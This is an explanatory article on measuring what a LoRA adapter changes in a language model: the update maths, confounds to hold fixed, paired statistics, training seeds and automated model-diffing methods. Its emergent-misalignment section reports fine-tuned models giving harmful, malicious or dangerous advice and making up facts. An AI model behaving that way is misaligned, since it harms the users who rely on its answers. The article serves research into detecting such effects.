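# Attributing changes in a language model's behaviour to a LoRA adapter: what comparing the model before and after tuning can show

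## What is a LoRA adapter, and why can its effect be isolated?

A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter is a small set of trained weights that engineers add to a language model without changing the model's own weights. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) proposed the method in *LoRA* as an alternative to full fine-tuning that needs fewer resources. In full fine-tuning, training may change every weight of the model. A full copy of GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, takes 350 gigabytes, while one of their adapters for it took about 35 megabytes.

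A LoRA adapter stays separate from the model, so an experimenter can run the same prompt with the adapter switched on and again with it switched off. If nothing else changes, any systematic difference between the two runs must come from the adapter. The "base model" in this comparison is the exact checkpoint (saved set of weights) on which the adapter was trained, which may already be a chat model that follows instructions. The "adapted model" is that checkpoint with the adapter switched on.

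### From text to probabilities

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software then picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. It usually picks by sampling, a random draw in proportion to the probabilities, so an unchanged model can answer the same prompt differently each time. If one answer with the adapter differs from one without it, that is therefore only weak evidence that the adapter had any effect.

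Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a transformer is mostly weight matrices: grids of numbers, set by training, that turn one vector (a list of numbers) into another by multiplication. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, lay out the sequence. The model first turns each token into a vector. Each layer then does two things at each position in the text. An attention block brings in information from that position and earlier ones, and a feed-forward block processes the position by itself, with one matrix multiplication, a nonlinear function applied to each resulting number, and a second multiplication. Neither block replaces the vector it receives; each adds its output to it. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), with h for the vector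 at one position and ℓ for the layer,

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + (attention output) + (feed-forward output).

This running vector is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel because it does no processing itself, and every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back. Each layer's output stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it.

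After the last layer, the model rescales the residual stream and multiplies it by one more matrix, which gives a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. For example, if the vocabulary has only two tokens, "yes" and "no", with logits 1.386 and 0, the exponentials are about 4 and 1, so the probabilities are about 0.8 and 0.2. Adding 5 to both logits wouldn't change these probabilities, because they depend only on the difference between the logits.

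Suppose the base model gives "yes" and "no" 0.5 each and the adapted model gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The standard measure of how far apart two such distributions lie is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For each token, take the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, weight it by the first distribution's probability, and add up:

KL(adapted ‖ base) = 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.376 − 0.183 = 0.193.

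The KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Its value depends on the order of comparison, and starting from the base model gives 0.223 instead of 0.193, so anyone who reports it has to state the order. It also doesn't show which answer became more likely. If the adapter had raised the probability of "no" to 0.8 instead of "yes", the result would still be 0.193.

### The low-rank update

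LoRA alters chosen weight matrices by this formula:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

W₀ is the original matrix, with d rows and k columns. Training leaves it frozen and changes only the matrices B and A. B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, so their product BA has the same shape as W₀ and can be added to it. Whoever trains the adapter chooses its rank r, which is set far below d and k, and the constant α, which scales the update.

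The adapter is small because r is small. In GPT-3 the vectors have 12,288 entries, so a square weight matrix holds about 151 million numbers, while B and A at rank 4 hold 98,304 between them. The small r also restricts which changes the adapter can make. *LoRA Without Regret*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, writes BA as a sum of r terms, each made of one column of B and one row of A. Each term adds its column of B to the output, scaled by how far the input points along its row of A. A rank-4 adapter has four such terms per matrix.

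Different sets of these pairs can give the same product BA. Doubling B and halving A leaves BA unchanged, as does any other invertible mixing of the pairs. The model's behaviour depends only on this product, so a single entry of A or B means little by itself.

Hu and colleagues start training with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so BA is zero and the adapted model is initially identical to the base model. Everything the adapter does later comes from training. Hu and colleagues put adapters only on attention matrices, but *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) uses them on feed-forward matrices as well. Thinking Machines found that attention-only adapters learned less well, even with the same number of trainable weights.

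### A worked example

This example uses a layer small enough to compute by hand, with two inputs, two outputs and a rank-1 adapter.

```
W₀ = [ 2   1 ]     B = [  1 ]     A = [ 1  −1 ]     α = 2,  r = 1
     [ 0   3 ]         [ −1 ]
```

With the adapter off, the layer multiplies the input vector (3, 1) by W₀ and returns (2×3 + 1×1, 0×3 + 3×1) = (7, 3). With the adapter on, the layer also multiplies the input by A, which gives 3 − 1 = 2. Multiplying B by 2 gives (2, −2), and scaling the result by α/r = 2 gives (4, −4). The layer adds this to its original output of (7, 3) and returns (11, −1).

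| Input | Output, adapter off | A times input | Change | Output, adapter on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | (7, 3) | 2 | (4, −4) | (11, −1) |
| (1, 2) | (4, 6) | −1 | (−2, 2) | (2, 8) |
| (2, 2) | (6, 6) | 0 | (0, 0) | (6, 6) |

Every change is a multiple of (1, −1), the single column of B, and the input determines only the multiple's size and sign. For (2, 2) the multiple is zero because that input is orthogonal (at right angles) to A, so the layer's output is the same as before training. In a real model, an input must be orthogonal to all r rows of A for this to happen. With 12,288 dimensions and rank 4, the adapted and original matrices still give the same output for every input in a subspace of at least 12,284 dimensions, though a real input will rarely lie exactly inside it.

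### Switching off, and merging in

Training never changed W₀, so the software can restore the "before" model by skipping the BA term. In PyTorch, a programming library for neural networks, the torchtune package has a routine that does this by setting a flag on every part of the model that carries an adapter and clearing the flags afterwards (PyTorch's *disable_adapter*). One use is direct preference optimisation, a training method that compares the model being trained with a fixed reference model. With the adapter off, the same loaded weights serve as the reference. Hugging Face's *LoRA* documentation describes how PEFT, a software library for adapters, can run some prompts in a batch through the base model and others through an adapter.

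People who fully fine-tune a model can of course keep the old checkpoint and compare against that. LoRA's advantage is that the whole difference sits in a small file, in matrices that one can name, and an experimenter can remove it, rescale it or take out a part. (The two kinds of training also leave differently structured weight matrices, as Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found.)

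Disabling the adapter recovers the base model exactly only for plain LoRA. PEFT lets users train the model's bias terms (constants added to a layer's output) along with the adapter, and Hugging Face warns that disabling the adapter then no longer restores the base model's output. Some variants alter W₀ before training begins. PiSSA, for instance, moves the largest components of the original matrix into the adapter, so skipping the BA term leaves a matrix without those components. Subtracting the adapter's starting values from its final ones fixes this by converting the adapter to ordinary LoRA. Hugging Face's *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* describes an option to fully fine-tune chosen layers alongside the adapter. A before-and-after difference then mixes the low-rank update with an unrestricted one.

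Caching can also spoil the comparison. To save time, software stores what attention has computed for earlier tokens. If the base model continues from a cache that the adapted model filled, its output still reflects the adapter's influence.

Merging gives the separation up on purpose. The engineer computes W₀ + (α/r)BA once, stores the result in place of W₀, and gets a model that runs as fast as the original, with no second calculation beside the first. On paper nothing else changes: in the example, the merged matrix

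```
W = [  4  −1 ]
    [ −2   5 ]
```

turns (3, 1) into (11, −1), as before. But W alone does not reveal which part of it was W₀. Hu and colleagues note that one can recover W₀ by subtracting the update again, which is true on paper and only roughly true on a computer. Many models store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which the numbers just above 1 lie about 0.008 apart and those just below 1 about 0.004 apart. Merge an update of 0.003 into a weight of exactly 1, and the sum rounds back to 1. Subtract 0.003 afterwards, and the result rounds to 0.996. The merged model has lost that piece of the adapter, and the "recovered" base model has an error it never had before. For a careful comparison it is safer to leave the adapter unmerged, or to load the original checkpoint afresh.

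### Why a low-rank update can have a complicated effect

A rank-1 change to a matrix has a simple effect within that matrix multiplication, but the effect stops being simple once a nonlinear step follows. Suppose the same toy layer is followed by ReLU, a common nonlinear function that sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the rest alone. For the input (3, 1), the output with the adapter off stays (7, 3), while the output with the adapter on goes from (11, −1) to (11, 0), so the difference changes from (4, −4) to (4, −3). For (1, 2) nothing is negative, and the difference remains (−2, 2). The two differences no longer lie on one line, so describing them takes two dimensions even though the update was rank-1.

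A transformer has dozens of layers, and a change that an adapter makes to the residual stream in one layer reaches every later layer, including those without adapters. Attention also spreads the change across positions, because altering the vector at one position affects how strongly later positions attend to it. So even if an adapter doesn't change the output of its own matrix for a given input, the model's final output may still change, and the formula for one matrix does not give that final difference.

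In *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, Prasanth K (2026) trained adapters of rank 4, 8, 16 and 32 on the attention matrices of Gemma-2-9B, which has 42 layers, and subtracted the base model's residual stream from the adapted model's. The average length of the difference grew from about 20 at layer 5 to about 330 at layer 38, and the difference varied along every dimension of the stream. Rank hardly affected the length, which at layer 38 was 321 for rank 4 and 331 for rank 32. Prasanth K equates this difference with BAx, the update BA times its input x. That holds exactly only for a single adapted matrix given the same input in both models, and by layer 38 the inputs differ. The lengths are also not measured relative to the length of the residual stream, so part of the growth may reflect the stream itself growing longer with depth.

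A low-rank adapter can still be powerful. Hu and colleagues adapted GPT-3 to turn plain questions into database queries and got 73.4 per cent right at rank 1, against 73.5 per cent at rank 64. Thinking Machines trained models to solve mathematics problems by reinforcement learning (training on rewards, here for correct answers), and rank-1 adapters did as well as full fine-tuning. Even a rank-1 adapter has three million trainable numbers when it is applied to all the weight matrices of Llama-3.1-8B, a model with eight billion weights. *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation* (2023) cites theoretical support from Giannou and colleagues, who proved that training only the normalisation layers, which just rescale and shift vectors, can make a random network match any target network that is smaller by a factor of roughly its width. However, Hu and colleagues did not expect a small rank to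 be enough to teach a model a new language, and Thinking Machines found that adapters fell behind full fine-tuning once the training data exceeded the adapters' capacity.

### Three questions to keep apart

A clinic might train an adapter on its letters to patients and find that the adapted model now ends many of its answers with advice to see a doctor. Switching the adapter off is most useful for testing whether the adapter caused this change. If the clinic runs the model with and without the adapter on the same prompts, enough times to average out the randomness of sampling, the adapter caused any difference that remains. However, tuning on almost any letters might have had the same effect.

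Identifying what changed is a separate problem, and it requires testing a wide enough range of prompts. The model may have learned to recommend doctors, or it may have become more cautious about everything, including law and money, and testing only medical prompts would not show which. Similarly, someone who tested the toy layer only on inputs like (2, 2) would find no change. The study of how two models differ is called model diffing. Some people use the term only for differences inside the models, a narrower usage also recorded on the discussion forum LessWrong, but here it covers outputs and weights too. Researchers often test a diffing method on a model organism, which is a model deliberately trained to have a known behaviour, so that they can check the method's results against that behaviour.

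Inside the model, the adapter might produce the change by detecting medical topics and responding to them, or by pushing every answer the same way whatever the topic. One tool for telling these mechanisms apart is the steering vector, a fixed vector that an experimenter adds to a model's activations (its internal vectors, such as the residual stream) to change its behaviour. Another is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few active features from a large dictionary. People can interpret many of these features. Prasanth K used dictionaries of 16,384 features for vectors of 3,584 numbers.

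Answering the first two questions does not answer the third. Someone who tested the toy layer only on the input (3, 1) could match the adapted layer's output, (11, −1), by adding the fixed vector (4, −4) to the base layer's output. On the input (1, 2), adding the same vector gives (8, 2), but the adapted layer gives (2, 8).

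## What must be held fixed before a change is put down to the adapter?

Switching an adapter on and off is a fair test of its effect only if everything else stays the same, including the checkpoint, prompts, chat template (the markers and fixed wording around the user's message), system prompt (the developer's instructions ahead of the conversation), settings for picking tokens, numerical precision and inference software. A difference in any of these can be mistaken for an effect of the adapter.

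### Mismatches that imitate an adapter

The easiest way to get a large false effect is to compare with the wrong base model. The adapter was often trained on an "instruct" checkpoint (a chat model), but the same family usually includes a pretrained checkpoint that only continues text. Suppose the pretrained model refuses 2 per cent of some prompts, the instruct model 8 per cent, and the instruct model with the adapter 13 per cent. The adapter raised the refusal rate by 5 percentage points, but comparing with the pretrained model would make the increase look like 11.

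Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) report in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* that an early draft compared an adapted model with the wrong base model. They had trained LoRA adapters to make several models reason in Greek, and the draft showed the adapted Qwen model improving on commonsense questions from 63.2 to 75.8 per cent. The 63.2 was the score of a different base model, OpenAI's Gpt-OSS. Qwen's own base model scored 82.4, so the adapted model had lost 6.6 points.

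Templates and system prompts matter nearly as much. Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, sent 400 harmful requests to Llama-2-7b-chat without fine-tuning it. The model gave very harmful answers to 16.25 per cent of them in one plain-text template, 4.75 per cent when the same text was wrapped in the model's chat markers, 2.75 per cent in a minimal chat template, and none with the recommended safety system prompt added. Someone who trained and tested an adapter in the plain-text template, but tested the base model in the chat template with the safety prompt, could therefore find a rise of 16 points that has nothing to do with the adapter.

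The main decoding setting is temperature, a number that divides the logits before softmax. A low temperature favours the most likely tokens, and at zero the software always takes the top one, which is called greedy decoding. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) gave 440 unsafe requests to two small models before and after LoRA tuning. The Llama models complied more often on average at temperature 0.7 than at 0, but temperature made no clear difference for the Mistral models.

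A model's output can vary even with greedy decoding, because rounding can make the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. In bfloat16, adding 0.0016 to 0.0027 and then adding 1 gives about 1.008, while adding 0.0016 to 1 and then adding 0.0027 gives exactly 1. When two tokens are almost equally likely, an error of this size can swap them, which changes the rest of the answer. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran unmodified models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size (the number of requests processed together). In bfloat16, the accuracy of one reasoning model on a mathematics exam had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups. For an ordinary instruct model, which writes much shorter answers, it was under 2 points. With 32-bit arithmetic, both figures were practically zero.

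People who use a shared server don't control the batch size. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Horace He of Thinking Machines, who explained in 2025 that batch size varies with the server's load, so the same request can get different answers. According to a summary of He's post, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 1,000 identical requests produced 80 different answers on standard software, but only one after He made the calculations independent of batch size. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) also lists GPU drivers and library updates as causes. It is therefore safer to run both models on the same machine in one session, with their requests interleaved, than to reuse base-model answers from last month.

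Quantisation, which means storing weights in fewer bits, should also be the same in both models. People often train an adapter on a 4-bit copy of a model to save memory. If they then compare the result with the 16-bit original, the difference includes any effect of quantisation as well as the adapter's.

Even identical settings can affect the two models differently. Kirouane and Petrocheilos's adapted models reason in Greek, which needs 2.3 to 2.5 times as many tokens per word as English, so a cap on answer length that suits the base model may cut the adapted model's answers short. Scoring can also mislead. All 12 of their tuned models seemed to lose 3 points on commonsense questions, but when they asked the same questions in a more constrained answer format, the loss became a gain of 1.7 points. The adapters had changed how the models wrote their answers, and this had been scored as a loss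 of ability.

### Comparing a model with itself

Running the whole comparison with the same model on both sides checks for many of these problems at once, because any difference it reports must be a false positive. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind used this test on an AI agent that interviews two models and describes how they differ. The team told the agent to assume the models were identical until it had strong evidence otherwise, and the agent's false-positive rate on identical pairs was low.

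An untrained LoRA adapter can show whether the software itself changes the model's answers. The adapter has no effect of its own because its B matrix is still zero, but the software has to load it and run the extra multiplications. If the answers with this adapter differ from the base model's by more than the usual run-to-run variation, the software is the cause.

The adapted model is also worth comparing with itself over repeated runs of the same test, because a control that uses only the base model can underestimate the noise. When Fraser and colleagues ran their safety test five times on the same models at temperature 0.7, the results generally varied more for the tuned models than for the base models.

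### Counting changes prompt by prompt

Suppose the clinic from the previous section puts the same 500 prompts to its model with the adapter off and on. The base model refuses 40 of them and the adapted model refuses 65. Because the prompts are the same, the clinic can pair the answers:

| | Adapted model refuses | Adapted model answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Base model refuses** | 30 | 10 |
| **Base model answers** | 35 | 425 |

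The 455 prompts on which the models agree carry no information about the direction of the change. That leaves 35 new refusals and 10 lost ones. If the adapter had no effect on refusals, each of these 45 changes would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even:

(35 − 10)² / (35 + 10) = 625 / 45 ≈ 13.9.

If there were no real effect, this statistic would exceed 3.84 about one time in 20, and 13.9 about one time in 5,000. The estimated effect is a rise of 5 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 2.4 to 7.6.

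If the clinic had ignored the pairing and compared 40 out of 500 with 65 out of 500 as if they came from separate sets of prompts, the corresponding statistic would be only about 6.6. The totals also don't show how many individual refusals changed. The same 40 and 65 could come from 25 new refusals and none lost, which gives a statistic of 25, or from 65 new refusals and all 40 old ones lost, which gives about 6. In the second case, the adapter would have completely changed which prompts the model refuses, though the total still rises by 25.

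If the model samples its answers, one answer per prompt is a crude measurement. It is better to draw several from each model, say ten, and compare the rates. If the base model refuses a prompt 3 times in 10 and the adapted model 7 times in 10, the difference for that prompt is 0.4. The clinic then averages the 500 differences, and the standard error is their standard deviation divided by √500. It must not treat the 5,000 answers from each model as independent observations, because ten answers to one prompt mostly give information about that prompt. Yuan and colleagues likewise recommend repeated sampling with error bars, or 32-bit arithmetic when only one greedy run is possible.

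The clinic will probably look at more than refusals. If it tests 100 behaviours at the usual 5 per cent level and the adapter affects none of them, it should still expect about five "significant" differences. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false findings among those reported. Each difference has a p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if there is no real effect. The clinic sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most 0.05 × k/m, and accepts the first k findings.

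Suppose the clinic tests ten behaviours and gets p-values of 0.0002, 0.004, 0.012, 0.03 and 0.04, with the other five above 0.05. The first five limits are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015, 0.020 and 0.025, so only the first three findings remain significant. But no correction helps if someone notices a pattern in the answers and then tests for it on the same answers. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) use this correction in the pipeline they describe in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, and they form their hypotheses on one set of prompts and test them on another.

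### The adapter, the data, or tuning as such

With these precautions, the on-off contrast can show that this adapter raised refusals. If the clinic also wants to claim that the content of its letters caused the increase, it needs a control adapter trained in the same way on different data. The number and length of examples, rank, α, adapted matrices, learning rate and number of training steps should all match. Ideally the two datasets differ only in the suspected feature, so the clinic might use the same letters with every "we cannot advise on this" replaced by an ordinary answer.

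The effect of the data is then the change under the clinic's adapter minus the change under the control. Both changes are measured from the same base model, so its score cancels and leaves the difference between the two adapted models. The base model is still worth running, because without its score nobody can tell whether the clinic's letters raised refusals or the control letters lowered them.

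A broader claim is that any fine-tuning makes this model refuse more. Tuning on one control dataset can refute this if refusals don't increase, but supporting it requires increases across several unrelated datasets.

Google DeepMind's agent ran into this ambiguity with a version of Gemma-2-9b that other researchers had fine-tuned to assume its user is female. The agent missed that behaviour but found that the tuned model wrote shorter answers with less formatting. The team suspects that many such models pick up similar side effects. A control adapter trained on equally short answers about something else would help show where these side effects come from.

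### A worked case: emergent misalignment

The best-known use of control datasets is in the study of emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. They fine-tuned models to write insecure code, and the models then gave harmful or malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, describe the three datasets in the original experiment:

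| Dataset | User's request | Answer in the training data | Broad misalignment in the original tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | Ordinary coding task | Insecure code, with no warning | Yes |
| Secure | The same coding task | Secure code | No |
| Educational insecure | The task, asking for insecure code for a legitimate purpose such as teaching | The same insecure code | No |

Training on coding tasks is not enough to cause the effect, because the secure dataset has the same requests as the insecure one and does not cause it. The educational dataset has the same insecure answers and does not cause it either, so training on insecure code is also not enough. The educational and insecure datasets differ in whether the user wanted the flaws. Betley and colleagues argue that a model can write insecure code for a teacher without bad intent, but that giving it to an unsuspecting user is harder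 to explain innocently.

*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that educational models write insecure code about as often as models trained on the insecure dataset, so the educational models did learn from their training. If they had not, a control like this would show little.

The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the model and the questions. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time on eight questions, but Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that Betley and colleagues had picked those eight after seeing interesting behaviour. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6 per cent. Sampling each of the eight questions hundreds of times would not have revealed the difference. GPT-4o was also tuned through OpenAI's own service, so outsiders can see little of the training and cannot switch an adapter off.

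Betley and colleagues fine-tuned the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct with a LoRA adapter and reported a misalignment rate of 4.7 per cent. According to Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, the adapter had rank 32 and used rs-LoRA, which scales the update by α/√r instead of α/r. When they repeated the recipe, they got a rate of 6.6 per cent of coherent answers, or 4.8 per cent of all answers, so the denominator must also be held fixed.

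Drake and Eberstadt then ran the secure-code control on the general-purpose Qwen2.5-32B, with both kinds of training. The figures are the insecure rate minus the secure rate, in percentage points of all answers, with 95 per cent confidence intervals:

| Model before tuning | rs-LoRA, rank 32 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Instruct | +3.31 (0.84 to 6.28) | +0.16 (−0.06 to 0.47) |
| Pretrained | +1.41 (0.47 to 2.78) | −0.03 (−0.28 to 0.16) |

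The insecure data made a difference with LoRA, but none was detected with full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning can produce the effect in these models, since training on bad medical advice gave about 22 per cent misaligned answers, against about 1 per cent for good advice. So the claim that the data caused the effect holds here only for a particular combination of data, model and training method. The LoRA result persisted when the template changed. Training on insecure code gave 2.1 per cent misaligned answers in the model's own chat format, against 4.8 per cent in the plain format used for training, and secure code gave about zero.

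The original educational control looked clean partly because of the prompts used to test it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the educational data through OpenAI's service, seven times with different seeds. The models almost never gave misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the prompt presented each question as material for a class, the rate rose to 7.1 per cent, while models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same prompt. GPT-4o showed hardly any such effect (0.3 per cent). Asking for insecure code for a good reason didn't fully prevent misalignment in GPT-4.1.

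### Does any fine-tuning do it?

Tuning in general seems to cause some damage. Schreiber and Goldstein used rank-32 LoRA adapters and saw some loss of alignment even after training on secure code, so they define emergent misalignment as the difference in alignment between adapters trained on insecure and secure code.

Drake and Eberstadt found a similar split inside the model. They measured the average shift in its activations after tuning and used cosine similarity to compare that shift with two directions, one running from the pretrained model to the instruct model and the other associated with misaligned answers. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, 0 unrelated and −1 opposite. All four tuned instruct models had moved back towards the pretrained model, with cosines of −0.75 to −0.80, whether they were trained on secure or insecure code and by LoRA or full fine-tuning. Only LoRA on insecure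 code also moved the model in the misaligned direction, with a cosine of +0.11. Someone who had looked only at the insecure adapter could easily have attributed the misalignment to the larger shift that all four models shared.

Fraser and colleagues tested the general claim more directly. They trained LoRA adapters on two harmless question-and-answer datasets, and in every case the models complied with more unsafe requests afterwards. They then tuned Llama-3.2-1B on the same questions, with its own answers in place of the human-written ones. Compliance rose far less, and with one of the two datasets it fell after the first pass through the data.

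This control rules out attaching and training an adapter, by itself, as the main cause. It doesn't quite show that the content of the answers caused the change, because a model trained on its own answers has little to learn. Dubiński and colleagues filtered such data in their own experiments because otherwise the weights would hardly change. A stricter control would use other new content that changes the weights by a similar amount.

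### Training seeds

The same data and training recipe can produce different adapters, because the random seed sets the starting values in A and the order of the training examples. In the most extreme case Fraser and colleagues saw, a Llama model complied with between 73 and 82 per cent of unsafe requests, depending only on the seed used to train the adapter.

Comparing the model's behaviour with the adapter on and off is enough to support a claim about that particular adapter, without retraining. Other seeds are needed to know whether another adapter from the same recipe would behave the same way. They are also essential for a claim about the training data, because each adapter is then one observation, and even ten thousand answers from one insecure adapter and one secure adapter compare only one adapter of each kind. Schreiber and Goldstein trained adapters on 12 open models with two seeds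 each. Two models showed emergent misalignment with both seeds, and three more with only one. On Llama-3.1-70B, the gap between insecure and secure on a ten-point scale was 0.99 points with one seed (not significant) and 2.06 with the other (significant).

Single-seed results can also suggest trends that aren't there. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) reports results for QLoRA adapters (LoRA on a quantised model) trained on 2,000 to 2,600 examples. With one seed, the error rate fell steadily from 0.049 to 0.035 as the data grew, but the average over three new seeds stayed between 0.040 and 0.041. Low ranks may make the problem worse. *How Small Can You Go?* (2026) reports that, for a model of only 60 million weights, the standard deviation of accuracy across three seeds was 6.3 percentage points for LoRA at rank 2, 1.3 at rank 32 and 0.8 for full fine-tuning.

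Kirouane and Petrocheilos worked out how many seeds they would have needed. Three rank-32 adapters for the same Qwen model, identical except for the seed, scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 per cent, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. To have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a true difference Δ between two recipes at the 5 per cent level, with a standard deviation of σ across seeds, each recipe needs about

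n = 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × σ/Δ)²

adapters. For their largest single-run effect, 6.3 points, that comes to 11 adapters per recipe, and for a 3.2-point effect it comes to 40. They could afford neither. Even these numbers are shaky, because three runs pin σ down only to somewhere between 2.3 and 27.7.

Some behaviours are more stable. Across the same three seeds, the adapted models always reasoned in Greek, and the typical length of their reasoning was 132, 148 and 152 words. The base model's was about 1,010 words, so three seeds were enough to show that this recipe shortens the reasoning.

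## How are differences between the two models' answers found and described?

The clinic in the previous section knew that it wanted to count refusals. Often nobody knows in advance what an adapter has changed, so someone has to compare the two models' answers to find out. The result is usually a sentence such as "the adapted model gives shorter answers", which then needs checking on prompts that weren't used to find the difference.

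Another method is to compare the two models' scores on fixed benchmarks, but benchmarks measure only what their designers thought of, and they can miss changes even in what they test. Pope and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B with a version that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on reasoning traces. On a yes-or-no test of narcissism, the fine-tuned model's probability of agreeing with narcissistic statements was only 0.04 higher. In free text, however, the original model gave blunt verdicts mixed with anecdotes and flattery, while the fine-tuned one analysed each statement step by step.

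### Proposing a description, then checking it

Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, had one language model propose descriptions and another check them. They showed GPT-3 five texts from each of two collections and asked it how the second five differed from the first. Repeating this with different samples gave 60 candidate descriptions. Because a pattern in ten texts may be due to chance, a second model then took 400 random pairs of texts, one from each collection, and judged which text in each pair fitted each description better. The system kept the five descriptions that best separated the collections.

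Zhong and colleagues tried this on 54 pairs of piles for which people had already written descriptions. A 13-billion-weight GPT-3, without fine-tuning or a checker, came close to the human description 7 per cent of the time. The best system, which used a larger GPT-3 fine-tuned for the task and a checker, came close 76 per cent of the time. In another 7 of the 54 cases, its best description was strongly correlated with the right one but meant something else, just as "people need shelter" is correlated with "there is an earthquake".

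*VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) compares pairs of answers that two models give to the same prompt. GPT-4o reads small batches of pairs and proposes axes along which the answers differ, such as formal to friendly. Two judge models (language models used to grade or compare answers) then mark which answer lies further along each axis. Judge models can favour an answer because it comes first or second, so each judges every pair in both orders, and a verdict that changes with the order counts as a tie. VibeCheck drops axes on which the judges barely agree or the models barely differ. It then looks for new axes in pairs where the existing axes fail to distinguish the two models' answers.

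For Llama-3-70B and GPT-4, the axes were enough to tell which model had written which answer 80 per cent of the time. Dunlap and colleagues also compared ChatGPT's answers with human ones. 200 people had earlier helped to list the differences between the two. VibeCheck found most of the differences on that list but missed that ChatGPT may make up facts. Dunlap and colleagues attribute this to a weakness of the model that proposes the axes.

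### Sorting a thousand pairs of answers

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, compared two newer methods that need only the models' answers. Both start with 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and one answer from each model to each prompt.

The first method resembles VibeCheck and has four steps:

1. Gemini 2.5 Flash reads each prompt with its two answers and lists the differences, noting which model shows each property more strongly.
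2. Software replaces the models' names with a placeholder and turns each difference into an embedding, a vector that lies close to the vectors of texts with similar meanings. It then groups nearby vectors into clusters. Thanks to the placeholder, "A is more verbose" and "B is more verbose" end up in the same cluster.
3. Gemini summarises each cluster as one testable sentence, the hypothesis.
4. The software restores the names and counts them. If fewer than 65 per cent of the differences in a cluster point to the same model, it discards the cluster.

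The second method comes from Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*. They feed the answers to a third model, the "reader", and use a sparse autoencoder to express the reader's activations as features from a dictionary of 65,536. The features describe the text the reader is processing, so the method doesn't require access to the internals of the two models being compared. For each feature, they calculate the share of each model's answers in which the feature is active at least once. A language model then describes in sentences the features whose shares differ most between the two models.

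Kempf and colleagues made several changes to this method, most notably giving the reader the prompt as well as the answer. "Yes, you should do it" means something very different after "Should I help my friend?" than after "Should I hurt my friend?"

Jiang and colleagues found that their sparse-autoencoder method uncovered bigger differences than two methods built only on language models, which cost two to eight times as much. Kempf and colleagues later compared the sparse-autoencoder method with the improved version of the language-model method and found that neither was better overall. The main difference was that the language-model method usually described a behaviour, while the sparse-autoencoder method often picked out particular words or symbols.

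### How often a description applies, and how reliably

To grade the hypotheses, Kempf and colleagues put 500 new prompts to both models. A judge model saw each hypothesis with a pair of answers in random order, and chose the answer that fitted it better, or neither. It did not know which model the hypothesis was supposed to describe. They then computed two numbers:

frequency = (prompts where the judge chose either answer) / (all prompts)

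accuracy = (prompts where the judge chose the expected model) / (prompts where the judge chose either answer)

An accuracy of 50 per cent is no better than chance. Jiang and colleagues had used a single score, frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1), which is the share of prompts that support the hypothesis minus the share that contradict it. Kempf and colleagues object that this score leaves out too much. A hypothesis with a frequency of 10 per cent and an accuracy of 100 per cent scores 0.1, but so does one with a frequency of 100 per cent and an accuracy of 55 per cent. On 500 prompts, the first has 50 verdicts for it and none against, while the second has 275 for and 225 against. The McNemar statistic, from the previous section, is 50 for the first and 5 for the second.

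One of their test cases was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fine-tuned on risky financial advice, which causes emergent misalignment. Kempf and colleagues do not state whether this version was tuned with LoRA, but *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a published 14-billion-weight counterpart as a LoRA adapter. These are some of the hypotheses about the tuned model:

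| Hypothesis | Method | Accuracy | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | Language model | 100% | 3.4% |
| Gives much shorter answers | Language model | 94.2% | 82.6% |
| Often makes up facts | Language model | 71.3% | 39.1% |
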